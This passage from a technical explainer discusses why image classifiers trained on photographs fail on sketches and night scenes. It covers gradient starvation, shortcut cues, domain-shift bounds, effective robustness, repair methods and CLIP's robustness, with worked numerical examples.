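yx / (1 + exp(ys)).

The factor 1/(1 + exp(ys)) is the probability the classifier currently gives the wrong label. Both weights start at zero, so this probability starts at ½ for every image. The average of yx is 2 × (0.95 − 0.05) = 1.8 for texture and 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98 for shape. After one step of size 1, the weights are half these averages, 0.90 for texture and 0.49 for shape.

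The best possible weights are very different. If the two cues are independent within each class, the loss is lowest when each cue contributes the logarithm of its odds of being right, which is ln(0.99/0.01) = 4.6 for shape and ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.9 for texture. The table gives the scores for three pictures of a dog.

| Picture | Score after one step | Score at the optimum |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph in which both cues are right | 2.29 | 7.54 |
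| Sketch with no texture | 0.49 | 4.60 |
| Sketch whose blank paper triggers the wrong texture | −1.31 | 1.65 |

After one training step, the classifier gives the photograph a 91% probability of being a dog, but gives the sketch without texture only 62%. If the sketch's paper resembles the surface of an envelope, the score is negative and the classifier gets the answer wrong, even though the shape is a dog's. At the optimum, the classifier gets all three pictures right.

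This classifier would reach the optimum with enough training, because its loss has a single minimum. The weight on shape begins to catch up in the second step, when it grows by 0.12 and the weight on texture grows by 0.10. But the calculation starts with a finished shape detector, while a deep network has to learn its detector from the same photographs as it learns to use texture.

### A fading signal

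Suppose the network learns texture first and raises texture's contribution to 2.9, the best value for texture on its own. It then gives the wrong label a probability of 0.05 when the texture agrees with the correct label and 0.95 when it doesn't. The average signal for increasing the weight of shape drops from 0.49 to 0.093. Half of what remains comes from the 5% of photographs in which the texture is misleading.

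The signal that reaches the shape detector is even weaker, because it is multiplied by the weight of the detector's output in the score. If that weight is 0.1 early in training, the signal is 0.0093. A network that trains for a fixed number of steps may stop before it has a good shape detector. It may also memorise the few photographs with misleading texture, which would remove most of the remaining signal.

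Researchers call this gradient starvation, the gradient being the set of signals that tell the training procedure how to change each weight. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term for cases where frequent features slow down the learning of rarer ones. Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, define it more generally. Feature i starves feature j if

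dzⱼ*/d(sᵢ²) < 0,

where sᵢ is the strength of feature i and zⱼ* is the fully trained network's response to feature j. In words, strengthening one feature leaves the network with a weaker response to another.

Pezeshki and colleagues prove that this happens when two features differ in strength and the network's learning of one is coupled to its learning of the other. The proof covers two classes and extremely wide networks, whose output is almost a linear function of their weights, so it doesn't apply directly to ResNet-50. They also trained an ordinary small network to separate two classes of points in a plane, and it used both coordinates. When they shifted the points slightly, so that a vertical line could just separate the classes, a network trained on the shifted points used only the horizontal coordinate. Longer training, batch normalisation and several other standard techniques made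 no difference.

The remedy that worked was to replace the usual penalty on large weights with a penalty on large output scores. In the equations for very wide networks, the new penalty removes the coupling between features. Pezeshki and colleagues point out that starvation can also be useful. If the dominant cue remains reliable on new images, it keeps the network from fitting weaker cues that predict the label only by accident.

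Animals sometimes learn in a similar way. Once an animal has learned that a flash of light predicts food, it may fail to learn a second signal that predicts food equally well. Geirhos and colleagues mention this "blocking effect" in their article on shortcuts.

### Simple cues and available cues

A related explanation is that networks favour simple rules. Shah and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, made artificial data with cues of different complexity. In one data set, a single threshold on the simplest cue separated the two classes, while the other cues required the network to distinguish five alternating bands. Scrambling the simple cue reduced the trained networks to guessing, but scrambling all the complex cues together had no effect, so the networks had relied only on the simple cue. This was true of fully connected, convolutional and recurrent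 networks.

Photographs are harder to analyse like this. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, observe that the early evidence came from partly artificial data because the field had no general, rigorous definition of a feature. It is also unclear whether texture is simpler than shape for a convolutional network. AlexNet needed fewer examples to learn the large letter in a Navon figure than the small letters that form it, contrary to what we would expect if texture were always easier to learn.

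Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, distinguish a cue's predictivity, the probability that it agrees with the label, from its availability, the ease with which a network can extract it. In artificial data, they made a cue more available by enlarging it, or less available by passing it through a series of nonlinear transformations. They then measured how much more a trained network relied on the more available cue than a statistically optimal classifier would.

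When the two cues were equally predictive, the networks relied too much on the more available one. When one cue was much more available, they relied mainly on that cue even if it was less predictive. The bias increased with the number of layers. Linear models had almost no bias, which fits the two-cue calculation, where texture's early advantage is temporary. A single hidden layer with a rectifier was enough to produce a lasting bias.

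Hermann and colleagues also derive a formula for the direction of the bias in a network with one hidden layer. The bias favours the more available cue if

(a₁²μ₁² − a₂²μ₂²)(a₁ − a₂) > 0,

where a is the size of each cue and μ is a number that increases with its predictivity. Their cues follow bell curves, for which a predictivity of 95% corresponds to a μ of 1.645 and 99% to 2.326. With the sizes from the two-cue example, texture gives (2 × 1.645)² = 10.8 and shape gives (1 × 2.326)² = 5.4. The result is positive, so such a network would be biased towards texture. The size of the texture cue would have to fall from 2 to below 1.41 to reverse this.

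The formula rests on several approximations and gives only the direction of the bias. The effect first appears in the ninth derivative that Hermann and colleagues calculate, so the theory is a weak guide to how large the bias would be in practice. Their experiments are better evidence of its size. They trained ResNet-18 on pictures of a coloured circle and a coloured square, where both colours helped predict the label. When the circle was much larger than the square, the network relied too heavily on the circle's colour, even when that colour was less predictive than the square's.

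The same pattern appeared with photographs of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. The bird was 99% predictive of the label, but as the background became more predictive, accuracy on birds with mismatched backgrounds dropped much further than it would for an optimal classifier. Shrinking the background or removing its colour improved the results. If the area a cue covers matters this much, fur has an advantage over an outline in photographs, regardless of which is simpler.

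### Equal test scores and different behaviour

A cue's availability can lead a network to a rule that is worse even on photographs. When two rules are equally good on photographs, the test score can't distinguish between them. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many different models that do equally well on held-out data. But these models may behave very differently on data from another distribution.

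If texture and shape each agreed with the label in 99% of photographs, a texture rule and a shape rule would score equally well on test photographs. The random starting weights or the order of the training images could then determine which rule the network ends up closer to.

Something like this may explain why the batch-normalised networks that Babaiee and colleagues trained varied so much in the worst lighting. The runs used the same design and kind of training images, but small differences between them can matter a great deal under conditions that the training loss doesn't constrain.

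### What a bound on the error can promise

Mathematicians have looked for conditions under which success in one domain does guarantee success in another. The best-known result comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. For a problem with two classes, any rule h that the classifier can represent satisfies

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½d(S, T) + λ.

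Here ε_S(h) is the error rate of the rule in the source domain, such as photographs, and ε_T(h) is its error rate in the target domain, such as sketches. The quantity λ is the lowest total error over both domains that any single rule achieves. The remaining term measures the distance between the domains:

½d(S, T) = max |P_S(h ≠ h′) − P_T(h ≠ h′)|,

where the maximum is over all pairs of rules h and h′. The domains are far apart if some pair of rules nearly always agrees in one domain and often disagrees in the other. This distance is never larger than the total variation distance mentioned earlier, because it ignores differences between images that don't affect any of the available rules. A further term allows for error when researchers estimate the distance from a limited number of images.

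Suppose a classifier can represent only the texture rule and the shape rule from the worked example, and that on sketches the texture rule is always wrong while the shape rule is still right 99% of the time. The two rules disagree on 5.9% of photographs and 99% of sketches, so ½d is 0.99 − 0.059 = 0.931. The shape rule has the lower total error, 0.01 on photographs plus 0.01 on sketches, so λ is 0.02.

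| Rule | Error on photographs | Bound for sketches | Actual error on sketches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texture | 0.05 | 1.001 | 1.00 |
| Shape | 0.01 | 0.961 | 0.01 |

The bound is very close to the actual error on sketches for a rule that uses texture, but too loose to be useful for one that uses shape. The distance and λ are the same for every rule, so using a cue that carries over does not lower a rule's bound. The bound guarantees a low error rate on sketches only if the error on photographs, the distance and λ are all small, but a large bound does not mean that a given network will fail.

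One can estimate the distance by counting disagreements between rules on unlabelled images. However, *KL Guided Domain Adaptation* (2021) points out that the maximum over all pairs of rules can be hard to estimate in practice. Calculating λ requires labelled sketches, which the user of a photograph-trained classifier lacks.

A small λ means only that a good rule for both domains exists. There is some evidence of such a rule for photographs and detailed line drawings, because VGG-16 did well on both after Singer and colleagues retrained its later layers. A network of this design could therefore have represented the rule from the start, but training on photographs alone didn't produce it.

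### Missing features or badly weighted ones

Because of gradient starvation, a network may never learn the features it needs. Or it may learn them but give them too little weight in the last layer. To distinguish these cases, researchers can freeze every layer except the last and retrain that one on images where the shortcut doesn't work. If accuracy rises sharply, the network had already learned the features.

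Kirichenko and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 with ImageNet weights to tell land birds from water birds, using training sets that differed in how often the background matched the bird. The table gives its accuracy for the worst of the four combinations of bird and background, and for the same birds on plain grey.

| Training pictures with a matching background | Worst combination | Plain grey background |
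|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

The network in the last row had never trained on a mismatched picture and relied heavily on the background, yet it recognised birds almost as well as the others once the background was removed. In a separate experiment with the 95% training set, Kirichenko and colleagues retrained only the last layer on a small set in which all four combinations were equally common. Accuracy on the worst combination rose from 74.9% to 92.9%. Average accuracy, weighted by how common each combination was in the training set, fell from 98.1% to 94.2% because the network got less help from the background.

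These networks started with ImageNet weights, so their bird features could have come from that earlier training. To rule this out, Kirichenko and colleagues also trained smaller networks from scratch on pictures with a handwritten 0 or 1 on top and a more complex image below. When the digit always matched the label, the networks relied on it completely and got every mismatched picture wrong. Retraining the last layer still gave high accuracy if the lower half was another digit or a piece of clothing, but not if it was a photograph of a car or truck.

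With a digit that matched the label 99% of the time, retraining worked well even for cars and trucks. This fits the fading-signal account. If the easy cue is always right, the network can push its loss towards zero without learning anything else, but a few exceptions preserve some of the training signal. Both explanations can therefore be correct. Starvation can leave a feature unlearned when the easy cue is perfect and the alternative is much harder, while in milder cases the network learns the feature but gives it too little weight.

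Reweighting achieved much less for photographs and renditions. Kirichenko and colleagues retrained the last layer of an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 on a mixture of ordinary and repainted photographs, which raised its accuracy on renditions from 23.8% to 27.2%. (The 23.8% is lower than the 36.1% that Hendrycks and colleagues found, perhaps because the network could choose among all 1,000 classes.) Training every layer on the same mixture gave 27.6%, so freezing the earlier layers accounts for hardly any of the shortfall. Repainted photographs may be too unlike sketches and cartoons to teach a network how to weight its features for them.

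Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2022), in *Domain-Adjusted Regression*, removed that limitation by retraining on labelled images from the test domain. They call this "cheating", since a network facing an unfamiliar domain would have no such labels. They trained ResNet-50 on several domains and froze its features, then fitted a new last layer to images from all the domains, including the one they had held back. The resulting network was 10 to 15 points more accurate than the best existing methods. Its accuracy was usually close to that of a network with every layer trained on all the domains, though on a few domains it was about five points lower.

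A last layer with enough inputs can sometimes fit almost anything, so a high score might be weak evidence that the features are useful. Rosenfeld and colleagues checked this by applying the same procedure to the network's features before it had trained on any of the domains. The results were much worse, so the useful features came from that training. But the training covered several domains, and the variety may have helped, so the result may not hold for a network that has seen only photographs.

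Yu and colleagues ran the closest test for sketches. They trained a new classifier on the features AlexNet had learned from photographs, and it did almost as well as a fully retrained AlexNet. Together with the results on birds, this makes bad weighting of existing features a better explanation than missing features for many errors on drawings. Loose sketches may be an exception, since retraining several layers of VGG-16 helped much less with them.

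Retraining the last layer can't recover information that earlier layers have already discarded. In the batch-normalisation example, a channel adjusted to daylight output almost only zeros at night, and no weight in the last layer can turn zeros into evidence for a dog. Recomputing the stored averages, as Lengyel and colleagues did, is a better remedy there because it changes the values at many depths. Kirichenko and colleagues cite later work also suggesting that the layers worth retraining depend on how the new images differ from the old ones.

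## How robustness is measured and which repairs have worked

Retraining on labelled sketches makes a network better at classifying sketches, but it requires knowing in advance which domain the network will face. Many researchers have instead tried to make networks robust without any images from the new domain. To judge whether they succeeded, we need to separate a gain in robustness from a general gain in accuracy.

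### Why the drop in accuracy misleads

Robustness can be measured by a network's accuracy on shifted images, which come from a different distribution than the ordinary test images, or by how far its accuracy drops between the ordinary images and the shifted ones. These two measures can rank networks in opposite orders. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of one network that classifies 80% of ordinary images and 75% of shifted images correctly, and another that scores 90% and 76%. The second network is slightly more accurate on shifted images, but its accuracy drops by 14 points, compared with 5 for the first.

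Accuracy on shifted images is a misleading measure of robustness because a classifier that is more accurate on ordinary images is usually more accurate on shifted ones too, even with no special robustness. The drop in accuracy from ordinary to shifted images is no more reliable, since a network that guesses at random on both has a drop of zero.

### Accuracy on the line

A fair comparison has to allow for the way the two accuracies normally rise together. The relationship is simplest in terms of odds. A network with 76% accuracy has odds of 76 to 24, or 3.17, of being right. The logit is the natural logarithm of the odds:

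logit(a) = ln(a / (1 − a)).

Taori and colleagues tested 78 networks with standard ImageNet training on ordinary ImageNet images and on a shifted set, ImageNet-V2, which contains the photographs from Recht and colleagues' 2019 repeat of ImageNet. When they plotted the logit of accuracy on one set against the logit of accuracy on the other, the networks fell almost exactly on a straight line. All of the networks were less accurate on ImageNet-V2, although people do about equally well on the two sets.

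Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, used more than 3,000 trained models to look for such lines in other kinds of images. They used the probit scale, which converts an accuracy into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve and gives results much like those of the logit scale. The table shows R², the share of the variation in accuracy on shifted data that the line accounts for.

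| Ordinary images | Shifted images | R² |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 | Same ten classes from another source (CINIC-10) | 0.991 |
| CIFAR-10 | Artificial fog | 0.990 |
| Satellite images | Later years, worst region | 0.984 |
| Computer-rendered objects | Altered lighting and texture | 0.975 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random noise in every pixel | 0.44 |

Longer training, a different architecture or more training images of the same kind moved a model along the line but not off it. On CIFAR-10, models trained on between 1% and 80% of the training set stayed on the line, as did older methods that are not neural networks. Taori and colleagues found that cutting ImageNet to as little as 1/32 of its size lowered accuracy but left networks on the same line.

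Networks trained on the same photographs seem to end up with similar weaknesses, although in theory networks with equal test scores could perform very differently on shifted images. Miller and colleagues offer a simple model of how this could happen. Each image is a point in d-dimensional space. The points of one class scatter around a centre μ and those of the other around −μ, with standard deviation σ in every direction. A linear classifier with weights θ has an accuracy of Φ(θ·μ / σ‖θ‖), where Φ is the cumulative bell curve.

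In the shifted images, the centre moves to αμ + βΔ, where Δ is a random direction, and the standard deviation becomes γσ. Substituting these into the formula for accuracy gives

Φ⁻¹(acc_Q) = (α/γ) Φ⁻¹(acc_P) + β θ·Δ / (γσ‖θ‖).

The last term is tiny when d is large, because two unrelated directions in a high-dimensional space are almost perpendicular. All the classifiers therefore lie close to one line of slope α/γ. If α is 0.7 and γ is 1, a classifier that scores 90% on ordinary images will score about 81.5% on shifted ones.

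The derivation assumes that the classifier was trained without any information about Δ. In this model, a repair can lift a classifier above the line only by supplying such information, for example through training images that resemble the shifted ones. Real photographs are far more complicated than the model, so this explanation of the lines is possible but not established.

*Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) compares these lines with lines fitted to how often pairs of networks agree. Measuring agreement requires no labels, so where the two lines match, one can estimate accuracy on unlabelled images.

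### Where the line breaks

The noise result in the table is an exception that matters for night photographs. When Miller and colleagues gave the noise the same pattern of variation as the CIFAR-10 photographs, R² rose from 0.44 to 0.93. Photographs vary much more in their broad areas of light and dark than in fine detail, but independent noise in each pixel, like much of the sensor noise in dark photographs, affects every scale equally. Two networks with the same ordinary accuracy may depend on fine detail to different degrees, so noise may reduce their accuracy by different amounts. Ordinary accuracy could therefore be a poor guide to accuracy at night, though neither group fitted a line relating accuracy on day scenes to accuracy on night scenes.

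The relationship disappears on Camelyon17, a tumour-detection dataset of tissue images from several hospitals. Models that scored 95% on images from familiar hospitals scored anywhere from 50%, which is chance, to 95% on images from a new one. This is the underspecification that D'Amour and colleagues described. On camera-trap photographs, networks pretrained on ImageNet followed a different line from networks trained from scratch.

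Accuracy on shifted images can fall as ordinary accuracy rises. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) show in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that wrong labels in the training data, combined with many irrelevant features, are enough to cause this.

A high R² can also be misleading. *ODP-Bench* (2025), a comparison of methods for predicting accuracy under distribution shift, gives an example in which a few very inaccurate models raise R² even though the rest show little linear trend. A plot of the individual models is safer evidence than R² alone.

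### Effective robustness

Where a line fits well, it provides the baseline that raw accuracies lack. Taori and colleagues define the effective robustness of a network f as

ρ(f) = acc_Q(f) − b(acc_P(f)),

where acc_P and acc_Q are its accuracies on ordinary and shifted images, and b is the shifted accuracy that the line predicts from ordinary accuracy. They fit the line only to networks with standard training.

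Suppose the line is logit(acc_Q) = logit(acc_P) − 2.3. Subtracting 2.3 from the logit divides the odds by about ten. A network with 76% accuracy on unshifted images has odds of 3.17, so it should have odds of about 0.317 on shifted images, or 24% accuracy. The table applies this invented line to four invented networks.

| Network | Ordinary accuracy | Predicted under shift | Actual under shift | Drop | Effective robustness |
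|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 76% | 24% | 24% | 52 points | 0 |
| B | 85% | 36% | 36% | 49 points | 0 |
| C | 76% | 24% | 41% | 35 points | 17 points |
| D | 85% | 36% | 41% | 44 points | 5 points |

B looks more robust than A by both raw measures, but both networks perform under shift exactly as expected from their ordinary accuracy. C and D are equally accurate under shift, but most of D's accuracy there comes from being a better classifier in general.

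A repair can raise effective robustness and still be useless if it lowers ordinary accuracy so much that the network does worse on both test sets. Taori and colleagues also measure relative robustness, τ, which is the repaired network's shifted accuracy minus the original network's. In one test, they scored networks on the hardest of several nearly identical video frames. Adversarially trained networks had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points, but the ResNet-50 versions had a relative robustness of −8.5 points. The adversarially trained networks lost less accuracy between frames, but an ordinary ResNet-50 was still more accurate on the hardest frames.

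Most papers that propose repairs don't report effective robustness, but we can sometimes infer its sign. If shifted accuracy generally rises with ordinary accuracy, a repair that raises shifted accuracy while lowering ordinary accuracy has positive effective robustness. Hermann and colleagues' augmentations (colour distortion, blur and noise) slightly lowered ResNet-50's accuracy on photographs but raised it on sketches by about seven points, a gain that a general improvement in accuracy can't explain.

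### Altering the training photographs

Training on altered copies of photographs is called augmentation, and Hermann's changes are one example. Another method, AugMix, applies several random chains of simple alterations to a photograph and blends the results with the original. Hendrycks and colleagues introduced DeepAugment, which alters the weights of an image-processing network and then passes photographs through it, producing distortions that would be hard to design by hand. The labels stay the same, so cues that survive the distortions become more useful in training.

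Researchers usually test these methods on ImageNet-C, which adds artificial corruptions such as noise, blur, fog and frost to ImageNet's test photographs at five strengths. Gains on these corruptions can be large. Mummadi and colleagues, for example, gained about 13 points by training on repainted photographs.

ImageNet-R, Hendrycks and colleagues' collection of renditions, is a harder test because its images are not altered photographs. Taori and colleagues found that DeepAugment combined with AugMix had a substantial effective robustness of 11.2 points on it, without any drawings added to the training set. But plain ResNet-50 was 56 points less accurate on renditions than on photographs, so most of the loss remains.

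Adversarial training also helped with renditions. One network that combined it with layers for smoothing internal features had an effective robustness of 22.7 points, twice that of the augmented network, but a relative robustness of only 5.7 points. If the original network lay on the line, the other 17 points arose because the repaired network was less accurate on ordinary photographs, which lowered its predicted accuracy on renditions. AdvProp, which mixes adversarial images with ordinary ones in training, had an effective robustness of only 7.5 points. But its accuracy on renditions, 57.8%, was the highest of any network without extra training data, so a user who needs to classify drawings would choose it.

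### Penalising evidence from small patches

If networks fail on sketches because they rely on small patches of texture, one could train them to ignore such patches. Wang and colleagues attached a second, very simple classifier to the first layer of AlexNet. At every position, it tries to predict the class of the whole image from the filter responses at that position alone. The main network trains to classify the image correctly while making the second classifier fail, by minimising

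L_main − λ × (average L_patch),

where each L is the usual loss and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If a patch of fur leads the second classifier to give "dog" a probability of 0.5, the patch loss is 0.69. If the probability is 0.001, no better than guessing among a thousand classes, the loss is 6.9. The main network's total is lower in the second case, so training pushes the first layer towards features that reveal the class only in combination.

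Wang and colleagues took a pretrained AlexNet and continued training it on ImageNet with the penalty. Its accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch rose from 12.0% to 13.1%. The penalised network correctly classified 1,617 sketches that the original had misclassified, including the Afghan hound that AlexNet had labelled a mop, but it misclassified 1,098 that the original had got right. It labelled three keyboards as crossword puzzles, perhaps because it gave more weight to the overall grid.

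A one-point gain on sketches is weak evidence of extra robustness unless accuracy on ordinary photographs stayed the same or fell. If sketch and photograph accuracy follow a line with a slope of 1 on logit axes, a network that classifies slightly more than half of ordinary photographs correctly would gain as much on sketches by improving about two points on photographs. AlexNet's first filters also cover only 11 × 11 pixels, and a penalty at that scale does not prevent the network from using larger pieces of fur.

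The penalty seemed to work much better on PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches in seven classes. Wang and colleagues trained on three of the domains and tested on the fourth. Accuracy on sketches was 62.6%, compared with 54% for AlexNet without the penalty, while the gains on the other three domains were one to four points. However, the network tested on sketches had trained on paintings and cartoons as well as photographs. The figure for plain AlexNet also came from an earlier paper by another group, so differences in training could account for part of the gap.

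### Looking for cues that hold in every domain

Invariant risk minimisation, which Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019, trains a network on several domains and favours cues that are equally reliable in all of them. In the earlier two-cue example, the best weight for a cue was the logarithm of its odds of being right. Suppose shape is right 99% of the time in two domains, while texture is right 95% of the time in the first and 70% in the second. The best weight for shape is 4.6 in both, but the best weight for texture is 2.9 in the first and 0.85 in the second. A network that uses texture can't have a last layer that is best for both domains, and the method penalises it for that.

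In the usual version, training minimises the sum over domains e of

R_e(f) + λ (dR_e(w·f)/dw)², evaluated at w = 1,

where R_e is the average loss in domain e. The derivative measures whether multiplying all the network's scores by a constant slightly different from 1 would lower the loss in that domain. If the scores are too confident in one domain and too cautious in another, both derivatives differ from zero and the penalty grows.

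The method depends on differences between the training domains. Fur identifies dogs about equally well in photographs from different places or cameras, so dividing ImageNet by place or camera would produce little penalty for relying on fur. The penalty should be more useful against reliance on backgrounds, whose link with the class varies from place to place.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tested invariant risk minimisation and other methods of this type in a common framework, DomainBed. Taori and colleagues report that plain training on all the domains together matched or beat all eight alternatives. This makes gains such as Wang's on PACS, which were measured against a baseline taken from other work, less convincing until someone repeats the comparison with equally careful plain training.

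These methods can help when plain training produces a model that relies on a shortcut. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) describes experiments on medical data with an artificial shortcut. Some of the methods outperformed plain training, but the margin was significant only when the shortcut was so reliable in training that the plain model depended on it entirely. Even then, they did much worse than a model trained on data without the shortcut. The failure on sketches is usually less extreme, because fur is a useful cue and networks already have features for shape.

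### Training that imitates human development

Infants start with blurred vision, weak sensitivity to contrast and little colour vision. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision* (Lu, Thorat and colleagues, 2025) trained networks on photographs altered to mimic how vision develops from birth to age 25. In one version, each pass through the training set corresponded to two months of life. The images were blurred and nearly grey at first, and became sharper and more colourful as training went on.

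To imitate contrast sensitivity, a program split each image into its spatial frequencies and deleted every component with a power below

T = P_max β(1 − C) / max(t/λ, 1),

where P_max is the power of the strongest component, t is the simulated age in months and C is the sensitivity at that age, from 0 to 1. The constants β and λ set the strength of the effect at birth and how quickly it fades. With β at 0.0001 and λ at 100, an illustrative sensitivity of 0.5 at 50 months gives a threshold of 0.005% of the strongest component's power. At 200 months with a sensitivity of 0.9, the threshold is ten times lower.

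On ecoset, a collection of 1.5 million photographs in 565 classes, a normally trained ResNet-50 had a shape bias of 34% and an accuracy of 63.0%. A mild version of the developmental training raised shape bias to 70% and accuracy to 65.0%. A stronger version raised shape bias to 83% but lost 4.3 points of accuracy. The strongest version reached a shape bias of 90%, close to the human range.

Contrast was the most important part of the training. In a separate comparison, simulating the development of contrast sensitivity alone gave a shape bias of 73%, and simulating blur alone gave 41%. Lu and colleagues explain that blur removes fine detail but keeps faint, broad patterns that convey texture more than shape. The contrast threshold removes those patterns too. The order also mattered, since networks trained on the same alterations in random order had a lower shape bias.

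Shape bias is a poor predictor of general robustness, so the other tests are more informative. Lu and colleagues tested 16 kinds of image degradation. Under strong noise, blur and bad weather, the version with a shape bias of 83% was about twice as accurate as the normal network. Because this version was less accurate on clean photographs, better ordinary accuracy can't explain its advantage. Familiarity may explain some of it, since the training images were blurred and low in contrast, but they contained no added noise, rain or snow.

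The strongest version was also better at recognising abstract shapes formed by the arrangement of objects in a scene, identifying 36.2% of them, compared with 8.7% for a normal ResNet-50 and 14.3% for one trained on repainted photographs. This result is better evidence of sensitivity to global shape than the cue-conflict test, because only the arrangement of many separate parts creates the outline. The method is therefore promising for loose sketches, but Lu and colleagues' main experiments did not include sketches or night photographs.

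*Learning to See Through a Baby's Eyes* (Cai, Lin and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to training without labels. It uses videos of objects, which add the continuous motion that infants experience, and the videos change from grey to colour and from blurred to sharp.

### Training on human judgments

In *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024; published in *Nature* in November 2025), Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues changed what networks learn about the relations between objects. They used human judgments about which of three pictures is the odd one out to adjust the features of a large pretrained network until its choices resembled people's. They then used this "teacher" network to pick the odd one out in many more triplets of ImageNet pictures, and trained other networks to reproduce its choices.

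Before this training, one of the networks had similar internal responses to lizards and to some plants and fruits, probably because of their texture, colour or background. Afterwards, its responses to lizards resembled its responses to other animals, and its choices matched human choices 60.5% of the time, up from 34.9%. When the network copied a teacher that had not been adjusted to human judgments, the match was only 47.5%, so the human data contributed to the improvement.

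The trained networks were also more accurate on tests whose classes contain different subtypes from those in training, such as other breeds of dog. On ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that ResNet-50 had misclassified, accuracy rose by up to 9.5 points. However, Taori and colleagues found that among networks more accurate than ResNet-50, each extra point on ordinary ImageNet photographs came with at least eight extra points on ImageNet-A. An improvement of little more than one point in ordinary accuracy could therefore account for the whole gain.

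All the networks in this study were transformers, and the shifts involved different objects and difficult photographs more than unfamiliar styles. Information that a lizard is more like a dog than a plant may help a network make less absurd errors on a sketch, but it doesn't provide a way to recognise the lizard from its outline.

### One shift or many

A repair might work on one kind of image because it suits that kind, or because it improves recognition more broadly. Comparing raw scores on two shifted tests can't show which, since more accurate networks do better on both. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025), a study of language models, deals with the same problem by subtracting from each score the part that ordinary performance predicts, then correlating the remainders.

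Taori and colleagues found that, across image classifiers with special training or extra data, effective robustness on ImageNet-V2 had a correlation of only 0.24 with robustness to artificial corruptions and −0.05 with robustness to adversarial changes. Robustness to brightness changes and blur was a better predictor than robustness to most other corruptions, but training on these changes did not substantially improve effective robustness on new photographs.

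By this standard, most of the repairs are narrow. Lengyel and colleagues' edge map helps at night because it cancels changes in light intensity, which has no obvious use for a pencil drawing. Augmentation helps more broadly. DeepAugment and AugMix improve results on both corruptions and renditions, but the methods in Taori's comparison added little or nothing on ImageNet-V2. Developmental training helps with many degradations and with abstract shapes, but it still needs to be tested on natural shifts. In Taori's comparison, only training on larger and more varied collections of images raised effective robustness on several natural shifts, and it did not always work.

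## Whether broader training data removes the failure

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) is the best-known case of training on a larger and more varied collection of images. OpenAI published the method in 2021 and used it to train networks on 400 million images with accompanying text. These networks lost far less accuracy on sketches than networks trained on ImageNet. Researchers have since tried to find out whether this is because CLIP networks can recognise unfamiliar kinds of picture or because their training images included sketches.

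### How CLIP learns from captions

CLIP trains two networks together. An image encoder, which can be a convolutional network or a transformer, turns a picture into a list of numbers, and a text encoder turns a caption into a list with the same number of entries. CLIP scales each list so that its squared entries add up to 1, then multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products to get a similarity between −1 and 1.

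At each training step, the program takes a batch of images with their captions and calculates the similarity of every image to every caption. If uᵢ is the list for image i and vⱼ is the list for caption j, the loss for image i is

−log [exp(t uᵢ·vᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(t uᵢ·vⱼ)],

where t is a learned number that magnifies the differences. This is the usual softmax loss, with the captions in the batch taking the place of a fixed list of classes. If a photograph of a dog has a similarity of 0.3 to its own caption and 0.2 and 0.1 to two others, and t is 20, the scores are 6, 4 and 2. The right caption then gets a probability of 0.87, and the loss is 0.14. A second loss works in the other direction and matches each caption to its image.

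To classify a picture, a user writes a short text for each class, such as "a photo of a dog", and CLIP picks the class whose text is most similar to the picture. Researchers call this zero-shot classification because it needs no labelled examples. OpenAI's *CLIP* describes an earlier project that trained a convolutional network on the titles, descriptions and tags of 30 million Flickr photos and reached 11.5% zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet. CLIP reached about 76%, matching the original ResNet-50, without using any of ImageNet's 1.28 million labelled training photographs.

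No annotators screen drawings out of CLIP's training set, so it can include a pencil sketch of a dog with whatever text the sketch's owner wrote beside it.

### Why the scores looked like a solution

CLIP networks were much more accurate on test sets that differ from ImageNet than would be expected of ImageNet-trained networks with the same ordinary accuracy. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, report that most ImageNet networks lost about 12 points on the new photographs in ImageNet-V2, while OpenAI's CLIP networks lost about six. CLIP networks' advantage over the expected accuracy, called effective robustness, was also large on sketches, other renditions and household objects photographed from odd angles.

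*Interpreting CLIP* (2023) compares networks with the same type of image encoder. Those trained on ImageNet typically lost more than half of their accuracy on the shifted tests. For each encoder type, the most robust network was one trained with CLIP on web data.

In *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024), CLIP networks were more robust than standard ones on natural shifts, which include sketches, but generally not on the benchmark's other tests. This suggests that CLIP's training does not make networks robust to every kind of unfamiliar input.

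### Captions, objective or images

Fang and colleagues listed five features of CLIP that might explain its robustness: the size of the training set, the kinds of image in it, the captions, the texts that describe the classes at test time, and the loss used to match images with captions. Size was already an unlikely cause, since training on more images of the same kind doesn't raise a network's accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of image beyond what its accuracy on standard test images would predict.

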